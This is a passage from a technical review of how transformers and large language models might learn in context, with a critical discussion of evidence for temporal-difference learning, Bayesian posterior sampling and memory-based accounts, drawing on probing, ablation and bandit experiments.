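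Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a larger transformer on plain histories of states, actions and rewards, without giving it an update to copy. For each recorded action, the transformer learns to predict the reward plus its own highest value estimate for the next step. At test time, it takes the action with the highest estimate. They also construct a transformer that can represent suitable values, and they bound how much reward is lost when the data cover the actions a good policy would take. They state that training may not find this construction, and they don't claim that the layers perform TD-like updates.

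Their tests measure only performance. Trained on random behaviour in Dark Room, the transformer collected an average reward of 14.5, compared with 9.3 when the team replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns and 0.4 without any context. The confidence intervals for the first two results overlap slightly and don't account for variation between training runs. The results suggest that TD is a useful training signal for a network that chooses actions, but they aren't evidence that such a network runs TD internally.

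### Whether the set-up gives the answer away

One objection to the Boyan's chain result is that the pretraining itself uses TD, so the transformer may reproduce the method that trained it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang answered this convincingly by replacing the TD targets with Monte Carlo returns. For each state, they ran the process for another 200 steps and trained the transformer to predict the discounted sum of the rewards. They used a 30-layer network, 20,000 random chains and 20 runs for each kind of target. Both kinds led to the same TD weights, with similar small deviations. Their minimizer theorem also covers Monte Carlo training.

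The layout of the prompt is a more serious problem, because each column already contains exactly the quantities in a TD error, and a few layers of linear attention can't perform many useful computations on such an input. The original team replies that training optimizes only for good value estimates, and that the same network could have run residual gradient. This is true, but it rules out only residual gradient as an alternative explanation.

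Xie, Chen and colleagues leave the next state's features out of the prompt, but a fixed operation in each layer copies every state's value estimate to the column before it. The network therefore still doesn't have to learn which state follows which. In the Q-learning experiment, a fixed mask specifies which candidate actions belong to each transition.

The actor-critic experiments directly test how much the prompt's layout matters. For each step, the standard prompt includes a precomputed direction in which to change the policy to make the chosen action more likely. When the researchers replaced this term with the raw policy features, the trained transformer no longer recovered the exact policy update, so in that case, at least, the standard prompt had provided part of the computation.

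Wang's team also acknowledge that their method needs a supply of randomly generated tasks and that they have not tried it in large environments such as Atari games. None of these experiments trains a network on a raw history of separate observations, actions and rewards and then finds TD in its weights.

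## Temporal-difference signals in the activations of language models

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, learned by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Its training did not include random reward processes or input arranged in columns of transitions, so any TD learning inside it would have had to arise on its own. Demircan and colleagues searched its activations and found features that rise and fall with TD errors. When they switched these features off, Llama did worse. This is good evidence that a large language model represents something like a TD error, but weaker evidence for TD learning, because a network can contain an error signal without using it to correct value estimates.

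### Fitting a learner to Llama's choices

The team first tested Llama's behaviour on the Two-Step Task, a simplified version of a task from psychology. In each episode, Llama chooses Left or Right, which takes it to a state called Apple or Orange. It then chooses Left or Right again and receives points, which ends the episode. Only the second choice earns points, and the same choices always have the same results. The prompt names the two actions, tells Llama to get as many points as possible and lists every earlier episode, from which Llama has to infer where each choice leads and how many points it earns. The team ran the task 100 times with 30 episodes each, choosing the actions in the first seven episodes at random so that Llama had some outcomes to learn from. Llama often found the best sequence of choices, but the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

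The team then fitted simple learners to Llama's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the learner gives Llama's choices a higher probability. Q-learning scored 2,729. A reward-only learner, which is Q-learning with the discount factor set to zero, scored 2,864. A model that repeats frequent actions scored 5,745, worse than guessing. The difference between the first two is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but on average Q-learning made Llama's choice only 2% to 3% more probable than the reward-only learner did.

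The reward-only learner is also a weak baseline. Its estimates for the first choice stay at zero, so it predicts that choice no better than chance. Any learner that takes the later points into account will do better, including one that plans. A planner stores the facts that Left leads to Apple and that Right earns 9 points there, and combines them when it has to choose. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two standard models of the original task: a pure TD learner, and a hybrid that mixes TD values with values from looking one step ahead. Demircan's team did not fit a planner or a hybrid.

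Llama's standard task had no rare transitions, so it would hardly have separated a planner from a TD learner. In the original task, each first choice occasionally leads to the "wrong" state. If Left leads to Orange in this way and Orange gives a large reward, a simple TD learner becomes more inclined to choose Left again, while a planner becomes more inclined to choose Right, the usual route to Orange. Neuroscientists use these rare transitions to distinguish the two. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from two macaques in which value estimates in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, flipped after a rare transition.

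### Finding features that follow the error

The fitted Q-learner supplies a value estimate and a TD error for every step. To look for counterparts in Llama, the team recorded the residual stream just before each choice, in each of the 80 layers. A recording consists of 8,192 numbers, and each number may contribute to representing several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, which rewrites a recording h as a combination of features. Its training minimises

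‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and f is the list of non-negative feature activations. The second term penalises heavy use of features, so that the autoencoder describes each recording with only a few. The training data were 18,000 recordings from the standard task and two variants, in which either the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. These changes cause large TD errors, which make a feature that follows the error easier to find.

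The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34 (r = 0.58). It jumped when the points or the transitions changed unexpectedly. The feature accounts for about a third of the variation in the error, but this figure is somewhat inflated. The team picked the best feature from 80 layers, and they averaged the Q-learner's error over the last four transitions because that window fitted both the behaviour and the activations well.

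They then tested whether Llama uses the feature. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set the feature to zero. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. They also multiplied the TD feature by −10, which the team's 2024 preprint calls clamping. Features in later layers then correlated less with both Q-values and TD errors.

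The final version, published at ICLR 2025, has the same main figures as the preprint. It adds the significance test, another alternative to Q-learning, a harder grid and two other language models.

### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama predicted another agent's moves instead of making its own. The team trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1, and every other step gave −1. Llama received each agent's history of positions, moves and rewards, and its predictions of the next move improved as the history grew.

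Llama could also improve by memorising the moves, so as a control the team kept the moves the same and set each reward at random to +1 or −1. Llama's predictions got worse, so it does use the rewards. Deleting the rewards made no difference while the agents were still exploring but hurt predictions later on. Swapping plus and minus signs did less damage than deleting the rewards. This is surprising if Llama computes values from the rewards in its prompt, because after the swap the agent appears to be heading for the only penalty. Llama may use the one unusual reward partly as a marker of where the goal is.

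The autoencoder features correlated most strongly with the Q-values of the agent that had produced the moves. In most layers, that agent's TD errors also matched the features better than the alternatives did, though the reward-only errors matched well too. The team switched off four features in four layers, all from layer 40 onward and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while switching off weakly correlated features in the same layers barely changed them.

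A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, that Llama might favour the action taken in each state during the best episode so far. This is close to the shortcut Sam Marks had suggested for Dark Room. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices in the Two-Step Task better than this look-up rule did. In the small grid, however, the rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's, because a trained agent repeats the same route. The team then built a seven-by-seven grid in which each episode starts on a random square. The look-up rule's accuracy fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. The features also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with look-up values, especially in the larger grid.

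These results rule out the look-up rule, but another simple strategy would pass the same test. The prompt gives every position as coordinates, so Llama could predict moves toward the place where earlier episodes ended, without estimating any values. A feature for the distance to the goal would still correlate with the Q-values, because Q-values in such a grid depend mostly on that distance.

### A graph without rewards

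The third task has no rewards. Llama reads a list of 401 words produced by a random walk on a graph of 15 words, which form three groups of five connected by a few links. Each word has four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor can predict the next word correctly only 25% of the time. Llama reached 24.3%.

TD learning can apply here because it can predict quantities other than reward. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table M in which M(s, s′) gives the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted. The TD error for one row of this table is

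δ = 1_s + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where s′ is now the next state and 1_s is a list with a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere. This list takes the place of the reward. In the earlier example of an agent that alternates between A and B with γ = 0.5, the row for A is (4/3, 2/3). Multiplying it by the rewards for leaving each state, 0 and 1, gives A's value of 2/3.

A network could also learn the graph by counting how often each word follows each other word. Demircan's team compared the two accounts by finding the best-matching feature for each state and averaging the correlations:

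| Quantity | TD account | Counting account |
|---|---|---|
| What the network knows | Successor representation: 0.62 | Transition frequencies: 0.49 |
| Its error signal | TD error: 0.60 | Surprise at the next word: 0.18 |

Switching off the feature in layer 64 that best matched the TD error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the layout of the three groups in the next layer. The team reported no control ablation for this task. After the ablation, correlations with the TD error soon recovered in later layers, while those with the successor representation stayed lower. This is difficult to interpret, because one would expect the two to recover together if later layers use the error to build the successor representation.

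### Reward, surprise and slow change

Much of the correlation with TD errors in the Two-Step Task could come from a simpler signal, the difference between the points received and the points expected. The table shows both errors when Llama repeatedly chooses Left and then Right and earns 9 points. It uses the team's settings (α = 0.1, γ = 0.99) but doesn't average over recent transitions.

| Episode | TD error, first choice | Reward-only error, first choice | Either error, second choice |
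|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0 | 7.29 |

The two errors are identical on the second choice, when Llama receives its points. They differ only on the first choice, where the TD error reflects the rising value of the next state. A feature that ignored future value could therefore correlate strongly with the TD error. Raw reward is easier to separate from the TD error, because the points stay at 9 while the error shrinks.

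The layer-34 feature might instead reflect surprise, since it jumps after unexpected events. A TD error is positive when an outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse, while surprise is high in both cases. Autoencoder features can't be negative, so a single feature could track both positive and negative errors only by falling below a baseline for the negative ones. Comparing the feature's responses to equally unexpected gains and losses would be a direct test. The team measured surprise only in the graph task, where they calculated it from transition counts rather than from the probability Llama gave to the next word.

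Slow trends over the course of a run may also raise the correlations. In the grid and graph tasks, the team averaged the TD error over the whole history. As the Q-learner improves, both this average and Llama's uncertainty about the next token tend to shrink. A feature that tracked Llama's uncertainty, or just the length of the prompt, could therefore correlate fairly well with the average.

Even a clear TD error doesn't show how a network arrived at its value estimates. A network that gets them by planning or look-up could produce the error as a by-product. A network might also use rewards without computing any TD error. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that some attention heads in the language model Qwen3-32B attend more to past answers with high scores, while others attend more to those with low scores.

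### What an ablation can show

The control ablations rule out two explanations for the drop in performance: that replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction is enough to cause it, and that removing any feature would have the same effect. They don't show that the damage is specific to TD errors, because the least correlated feature in a layer may also be rarely active or have little influence on the output. A stricter control would ablate a similarly strong feature that tracks reward, surprise or position. Multiplying a feature by −10 also pushes the activations far outside their normal range, which could disrupt many computations at once.

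TD learning also requires the error to change a particular estimate. Suppose researchers raised the error feature just after Llama chose Left in Apple. If the feature drives a value update, Llama should be more likely to choose Left the next time it reaches Apple, and its choices in Orange should stay the same. The published ablations show that Llama's performance depends on the features, but they don't test for this targeted change.

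It is also unclear where the update would take place. In the transformers that Wang and colleagues constructed, each layer recalculates a TD error for every past transition. The Q-learner that Demircan's team fitted instead corrects its estimates as the episodes go by. A match between Llama's activations and the Q-learner's errors at the moment of choice doesn't show whether Llama carries value estimates forward between episodes or recomputes them from the whole prompt.

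Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar results in the grid and graph tasks. In the Two-Step Task, both models played worse than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately, yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as well as Llama's did. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to Llama. But it also weakens the evidence that the features are connected to learning, since these models had TD-like features even though they learned the task less well.

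### Copying word pairs

Demircan's team did not determine whether induction heads could produce the TD-like features. If B followed A earlier, these attention heads predict B the next time A appears. They rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

The strongest case for this explanation comes from a similar graph task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave a smaller Llama random walks on graphs of unrelated words and found that its activations came to mirror the layout of the graph. They took this as a sign that the model reorganises its representations to solve the task. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, replied that the model can solve the task by copying word pairs, since every pair in a random walk is a valid step. On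 a four-by-four grid, Llama-3.1-8B normally gives about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

Previous-token heads may also explain the map-like layout. In a random walk, the word before the current one is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's representation with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced a recognisable grid.

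The calculation is close to the successor representation. If T is the table of transition probabilities, Arditi's step multiplies the original vectors by I + T, where I is the identity matrix. The successor representation is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Neighbour mixing therefore supplies the first two terms of M, apart from the discount. Activations formed this way should resemble M more than they resemble T, because T lacks the first term. This could explain at least part of the gap between 0.62 and 0.49 in Demircan's results without any TD learning. It doesn't obviously explain why TD errors matched so much better than surprise. Arditi's experiments cover only one small grid, and they don't explain why the layout appears so late in the sequence when the previous-token heads are active from the start.

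Induction heads may also be more flexible than the basic rule suggests. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes induction heads that learn from the context what to attend to, which lets them predict repeated patterns with several levels of structure.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and a ring, and found the two layouts in separate directions in its activations. They argue that copying pairs would have blended the two. When they moved late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. This second result may not show that the model represents the whole graph, because a late-layer activation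 at the last position may already contain the finished prediction. Adding a single averaged "grid minus ring" direction is a better test. It produced about 45% of the full shift between the two graphs, but had much less effect on the pairs missing from the ring prompt. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the whole graph. Neither mechanism requires TD errors.

### Neurons that follow a model's chance of success

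Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in models solving maths problems. A neuron here means one of the numbers in the residual stream. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. The dopamine neurons are named after the brain cells whose firing resembles a TD error.

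To find value neurons, the team train a probe, a small separate network that reads one layer's activations and predicts this probability. They then remove the inputs to which the probe gives the least weight. The probe works about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs, which the team call value neurons. Before the model starts its answer, the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail only 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Using only the length of the question gives 62%. At the end of the answer, the probe usually exceeds 80%.

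The researchers train the value probe with TD learning, as *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had done to estimate how difficult a question is for a model. The TD updates change the probe's weights, so the probe's success does not show that the language model itself performs TD updates.

To find the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divide each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they have the model complete the solution several times and count how often it succeeds. Since the only reward comes at the end and there is almost no discount, the TD error for a paragraph is the change in the success rate. If the rate rises from 40% to 90%, the error is 0.5. They train a second probe to predict these errors from the activations and again remove most of its inputs.

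In one example, a neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall match between predicted and measured errors is much weaker. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean correlation across all layers was 0.281 when only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3 were included, and 0.152 when the threshold was 0.1.

These errors differ in kind from the ones Demircan's team looked for. In the Two-Step Task, Llama has to learn the value of each choice from the points in its prompt. A maths problem comes with no rewards in the context, so the model relies on what it learned in training about which solutions look promising. A dopamine neuron could respond to a good or bad paragraph without changing any estimate the model uses later. To demonstrate in-context TD learning, an experiment would have to show that an error on one problem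 changes the model's estimates on a later, similar one.

Switching off the value neurons has a large effect. The team set the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time, and tested the model on MATH500, a set of maths problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over four early layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2 |
| Value neurons | 20.3 |
| Random neurons | 74.6 |
| Neurons from a probe for next-token prediction | 76.4 |
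| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6 |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8 |

In layer 2, the same intervention lowered accuracy by 38 to 40 points on two sets of maths problems and by 16 points on a science test, but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. The team suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. Alternatively, accuracy may have fallen more on the reasoning problems because they involve longer answers, which give small disruptions more chances to add up.

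Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different samples of answers may select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Switching off several known types of influential neuron did much less damage, which partly answers the second concern. Nell Watson has since run an independent pre-registered replication, which the team say improved their understanding of the results.

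The probe for dopamine neurons is useful regardless of the mechanism behind it. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems when the probe chose among four candidate continuations after each paragraph, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 44% of the top 1% of value neurons were also in the top 1% of a version later trained with rewards for correct answers, compared with 1% expected by chance. Pretraining on text may therefore be enough for a model to form a rough estimate of whether its answer is going well.

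## The view that the learner infers its task by Bayesian updating

On the Bayesian view, a network that appears to learn by trial and error is inferring which task it faces, among those it already represents. It updates the probabilities of these tasks with each step in its context.

The best argument for this view comes from the training loss. Ma and colleagues' result about algorithm distillation is one instance, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for prediction. With the same kind of log loss, a predictor that doesn't know which task it faces does best by weighting every task by its posterior probability (its probability given the sequence so far). A network with enough capacity and training will therefore predict as a Bayesian would, at least on sequences like those in training. Unlike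 the constructions for TD learning, the argument doesn't depend on a particular architecture or prompt layout.

### A bandit with two arms

Suppose each arm of a two-armed bandit pays either 0 or 1, and its payout probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has paid on 3 of 4 pulls and arm 2 on 1 of 2. For an arm that has paid s times and failed f times, Bayes' rule makes the posterior density of its payout probability p proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. This is the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The posterior is therefore Beta(4, 2) for arm 1, with mean 2/3, and Beta(2, 2) for arm 2, with mean 1/2.

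Posterior sampling, which in bandits also goes by the name of Thompson sampling, draws one payout probability from each posterior and pulls the arm with the higher draw. It picks arm 1 with probability

P(p₁ > p₂) = ∫₀¹ 20x³(1 − x) · (3x² − 2x³) dx = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

The first factor is the density of Beta(4, 2) at x, and the second is the probability that a draw from Beta(2, 2) falls below x. The order of the pulls doesn't affect the calculation. The number of pulls and the total reward for each arm are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information in the record about the payout probabilities.

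Posterior sampling is suboptimal. It tries arm 2 with probability 2/7 however many pulls remain. If only one pull remains, it earns 0.62 on average, while choosing arm 1 earns 0.67. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises the expected reward over all the remaining pulls, so it tries arm 2 only when it expects the information to increase later rewards by more than it gives up on this pull.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

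Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a training method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). To make a training example, they draw a task and collect a record D of interactions with it, for instance by acting at random. They then pick a query state s and label it with a*, the best action there. The transformer reads the record and the query and outputs a probability for each action. Its loss is

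L(θ) = − Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ is the first j steps of the record and M_θ is the transformer with weights θ. In a new task, the transformer has only the record and no labels. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats this method and algorithm distillation as special cases of one procedure, with different algorithms supplying the labels.

In the two-armed example, arm 1 is the better arm in 5/7 of the training bandits whose records show 3 payouts in 4 pulls of arm 1 and 1 payout in 2 pulls of arm 2. A network that gives arm 1 a probability of 5/7 has an average loss of 0.60 on these records, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.89. Training therefore pushes the output towards 5/7. A program that samples its action from this output behaves just like posterior sampling, even though the network doesn't need to draw a payout probability. The agent explores because the record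 leaves the best arm uncertain, although the loss contains no term for exploration.

Lee's team trained the transformer on five-armed bandits and tested it for 500 pulls. It matched UCB and Thompson sampling, two hand-designed exploration algorithms. Another experiment used linear bandits, in which the arms' payouts depend on shared features, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The transformer did much better than that version and nearly matched LinUCB, which receives the features in advance. This is strong evidence that the transformer wasn't imitating the records. The Bayesian view also predicts this performance, because the structure affects which arm is likely to be best.

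In a ten-by-ten Dark Room, the team trained the transformer on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given a record of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, the transformer achieved a return of 61.5. It went straight to the goal whenever the record contained a visit there. A transformer using Sam Marks's shortcut would do the same, so the bandit results are better evidence for Bayesian inference.

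*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces rewards with preferences between alternatives. Its version of the DPT receives only states and these preferences, both during and after training, and still generalises well to new tasks. On the Bayesian view, preferences can provide evidence about the task just as rewards do. A network that ran TD learning would first have to reconstruct rewards from the preferences.

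### Keeping to one hypothesis for a whole episode

When a task has several steps, an agent using posterior sampling should draw one hypothesis at the start of each episode and follow the best policy for it until the end. Suppose the goal in a dark corridor is equally likely to be at the left or right end. An agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would keep turning around.

The original DPT samples each action separately, so Lee and colleagues changed the training slightly for their proof. The network also receives a list of states together with the best action in each. In a new task, the program fills this list with the agent's own moves from the current episode. If the agent's first move happens to be left, the network reads this as evidence that left was the best move, and it continues left. Sampling one action after another in this way gives the same distribution of paths as drawing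 a task and following its best policy. Lee's theorem states that the two are exactly equal, under two main assumptions:

- The network's outputs equal the true conditional probabilities under the training distribution, for every record and query.
- The actions in the training records depend only on what the agent had observed so far, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.

An expert's record violates the second condition because the expert's choices reveal the answer. The artificial histories of Zisman and colleagues also violate it, because the program that generated them had access to the goal's location.

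Lee's team also put an upper bound on the regret, the reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy. The bound grows with how much more common a task is in testing than in pretraining, and it doesn't cover tasks that pretraining left out. This gap is a weakness of the strict Bayesian view, since no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. Kirsch's network improved at balancing a pole after training only on scrambled versions of a four-legged robot. A defender could reply that the scrambling gave the network a very broad prior, but then it is hard to say which tasks that prior excludes.

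### Earlier evidence from recurrent networks

The Bayesian account is older than the DPT. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that networks with memory learn near-optimal strategies because their memory comes to hold sufficient statistics. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this with LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks. They chose tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and they earned nearly the same reward on the bandits as the Bayes-optimal agent. Because the bandit agents trained on reward, they were compared with Bayes-optimal behaviour rather than posterior sampling.

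Mikulik's team also compared the agents' memories. They trained one small network to translate the LSTM's state into the ideal agent's summary of the evidence, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The first translation preserved the agents' outputs well, but the second often did not, probably because the LSTM stores more information than the task requires. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal agent in the same state, but they may put the LSTM in two different ones.

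The structural result is weaker than the behavioural one, because the states of an untrained LSTM often matched the ideal summaries about as well as those of a trained one. A large random network retains traces of all its inputs, so a translator can recover the counts from its states. Finding the counts there is poor evidence that a network has learned Bayesian updating, unless the network also uses them correctly to produce its outputs.

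### Two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet

Lee's theorem assumes a perfect fit, which no real network achieves. In October 2026, Weiqin Chen and three colleagues at Purdue University tested trained networks in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* They define a posterior sampler broadly, as any agent whose action probabilities are an average over hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its posterior probability. They derive two conditions from this definition.

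Records with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. In the two-armed example, any record with the same pulls and payouts must give arm 1 a probability of 5/7. Chen's team changed records in two ways that preserve the statistic. They sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that cancels out.

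The other condition is the martingale property, which means that an agent can't change its expected opinion by imagining more data. Suppose the agent in the example imagines one more pull of arm 2, which pays with probability 1/2. A payout would lower the probability of choosing arm 1 to 25/42, and a failure would raise it to 35/42. The average is 30/42, which equals the original 5/7. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to test language models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The models' predictions drifted over long runs of self-generated data.

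The standard DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't imagine new data. Chen's team therefore added two variants:

| Model | What it learns to predict | Records with the same statistic | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best arm | Violated in every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | The best arm and its reward | Violated in every test | Violated in every test |
| GDPT | The next arm and reward in a record of Thompson sampling | Violated in every test | Violated in all but two tests |

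The tests covered Gaussian bandits, which have five arms with normally distributed rewards; Bernoulli bandits, which have five arms with rewards of 0 or 1; and linear bandits, which have ten arms with shared features. They used records that the models had collected and records from other policies. Both exceptions were in Bernoulli bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling even though the two methods' action probabilities differed. Good performance alone therefore does not show that an agent is a posterior sampler. For example, if two arms give average rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, an agent can divide its pulls between them in almost any way and lose very little reward.

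### How large the violations are

The violations are systematic, but they are small to moderate compared with their own variation. The p-values are extremely small partly because the sample size was 5,000. The test statistic is T² = Nd², where N is the sample size and d is the average shift in the action probabilities, divided by how much the shift varies from record to record. When the team sorted records of 50 pulls from another policy in Gaussian bandits, the DPT's result had a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹², which implies d ≈ 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation. The weakest DPT result, in linear bandits, gives d ≈ 0.08, and the p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in the Gaussian tests imply a d of at least 0.5. This measure doesn't give the shift in percentage points.

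The tests also depart from the training data in ways that affect the conclusion. Fifty different rewards in random order have a chance of 1 in 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) of being sorted already, so the training loss hardly constrains what a network does with a sorted record. The replacement test has a similar problem, because the replacement noise has a standard deviation of almost 0.6, while the rewards in training had one of 0.3. This difference would not affect an exact posterior sampler given the true noise level, but a network that had learned to estimate the noise from the record could justifiably respond to it.

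The martingale result for DPT′ has another possible explanation. DPT′ learns the reward of the best arm, and an arm's expected reward is higher if we assume it is the best. In the two-armed example, arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.50 given the record, but 0.71 if we also know that it is better than arm 1. If DPT′ generates rewards at the higher rate and then treats them as ordinary pulls, its probabilities will drift even if it has learned its training task perfectly. GDPT learns from ordinary pulls and doesn't have this problem, so its failures are more informative.

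In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could make no difference. Both still failed the replacement test, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test. They conclude that sensitivity to order isn't the main cause of the violations. However, the remaining failures come from the two tests with the alternative explanations above, and the team couldn't rebuild GDPT in the same way. I think their results refute exact posterior sampling but don't show how far these networks are from it on ordinary records.

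### Approximate inference

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring how far a predictor's probabilities are from the Bayesian ones by the extra log loss that results. Part of this extra loss comes from sensitivity to order, and they calculate that part by comparing a prediction from one ordering with the average over many orderings.

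They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 outcomes of a simulated coin, mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each model's next prediction, and scored the result. The extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. For comparison, predicting heads with 58% probability when the coin is fair adds 0.020 bits of loss. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, especially after few examples, when the two differ most. After 3 payouts in 4 pulls, for example, the raw frequency is 0.75, while the Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior is 0.67.

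Chlon's experiments concern prediction, and a small error in a prediction can matter more when an agent acts on it and then learns from the outcome. Still, the approach gives an approximate version of the Bayesian view, in which the network's average loss is close to the Bayesian minimum on the kind of records it receives. The tests of sorted and altered records don't contradict this version.

In a weaker version of this view, Bayesian inference describes only the target of training. A posterior sampler has the lowest loss, so training moves the network towards one, and how close it gets depends on its capacity and its data. This version explains why the DPT explores and why it exploits the structure of linear bandits. But it does not identify the mechanism, since a network could reach nearly the same probabilities by counting payouts, comparing the record with remembered tasks, or correcting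 value estimates.

### Bayesian inference by way of TD errors

Correcting value estimates can even be an exact form of Bayesian updating. With a uniform prior, the mean m of an arm's posterior after n pulls changes on the next reward r as follows:

m ← m + (r − m)/(n + 3)

This is a TD update with no next state and a step size that shrinks with each pull. Arm 2 has a mean of 0.5 after two pulls. If the third pull gives a reward of 1, the update gives 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, which is the mean of Beta(3, 2).

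The connection extends to tasks with several states. *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2014) treats the value function as a hidden quantity and each transition as a noisy measurement of it. If the values are right, the reward should be V(S) − γV(S′) on average. The TD error is the actual reward minus this prediction. A Kalman filter, a standard Bayesian method for tracking hidden quantities, multiplies the error by a gain that is larger when the estimates are more uncertain. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) derives the ordinary TD update as a special case of such a filter. In research on animal learning, *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* combines Bayesian filtering with TD learning and describes their assumptions as different but not mutually exclusive.

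A transformer could therefore compute TD errors in its layers and still behave roughly like a Bayesian. Chen's results don't favour the TD account over the Bayesian one either. The network Wang and colleagues constructed adds up corrections from all transitions with equal weight, so it too would give the same answer if the transitions were reordered. TD learning with a constant step size does depend on order. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and the step size is one half, a payout followed by a failure gives 0.375, and a failure followed by a payout gives 0.625. A Bayesian who expected the payout probabilities to drift would also give recent pulls more weight, although the probabilities never drifted in Chen's training tasks.

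The two accounts do differ in how they treat uncertainty. Suppose arm 2 had paid on 100 of 200 pulls instead of 1 of 2. Its observed mean would still be 0.5, but posterior sampling would choose arm 1 about 81% of the time instead of 71%, because arm 2's true mean would be much less likely to be well above 0.5. An agent that stored only value estimates would treat the two records alike. Such an experiment could show whether a network tracks its uncertainty, but not how it stores what it has learned. Fang and Rajan investigated that storage by analysing a transformer trained with Lee's method.

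## The view that the learner stores partial answers in its memory

A transformer that stores partial answers does much of its computation before it has to choose an action. While it processes its memories, it might work out where each state lies or whether a remembered move leads towards the reward. Fang and Rajan (2025) came to this view in *From memories to maps* after they searched a small trained transformer for TD-style value learning and step-by-step planning and found neither.

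Storing partial answers is attractive mainly because it makes good use of a shallow network. If the current step had to trace a route to a reward twelve moves away, one move per layer, a three-layer network would fail. With a hundred transitions in the context, the same three layers run at a hundred positions, and the current step only has to collect the partial answers stored there.

### New mazes with new codes

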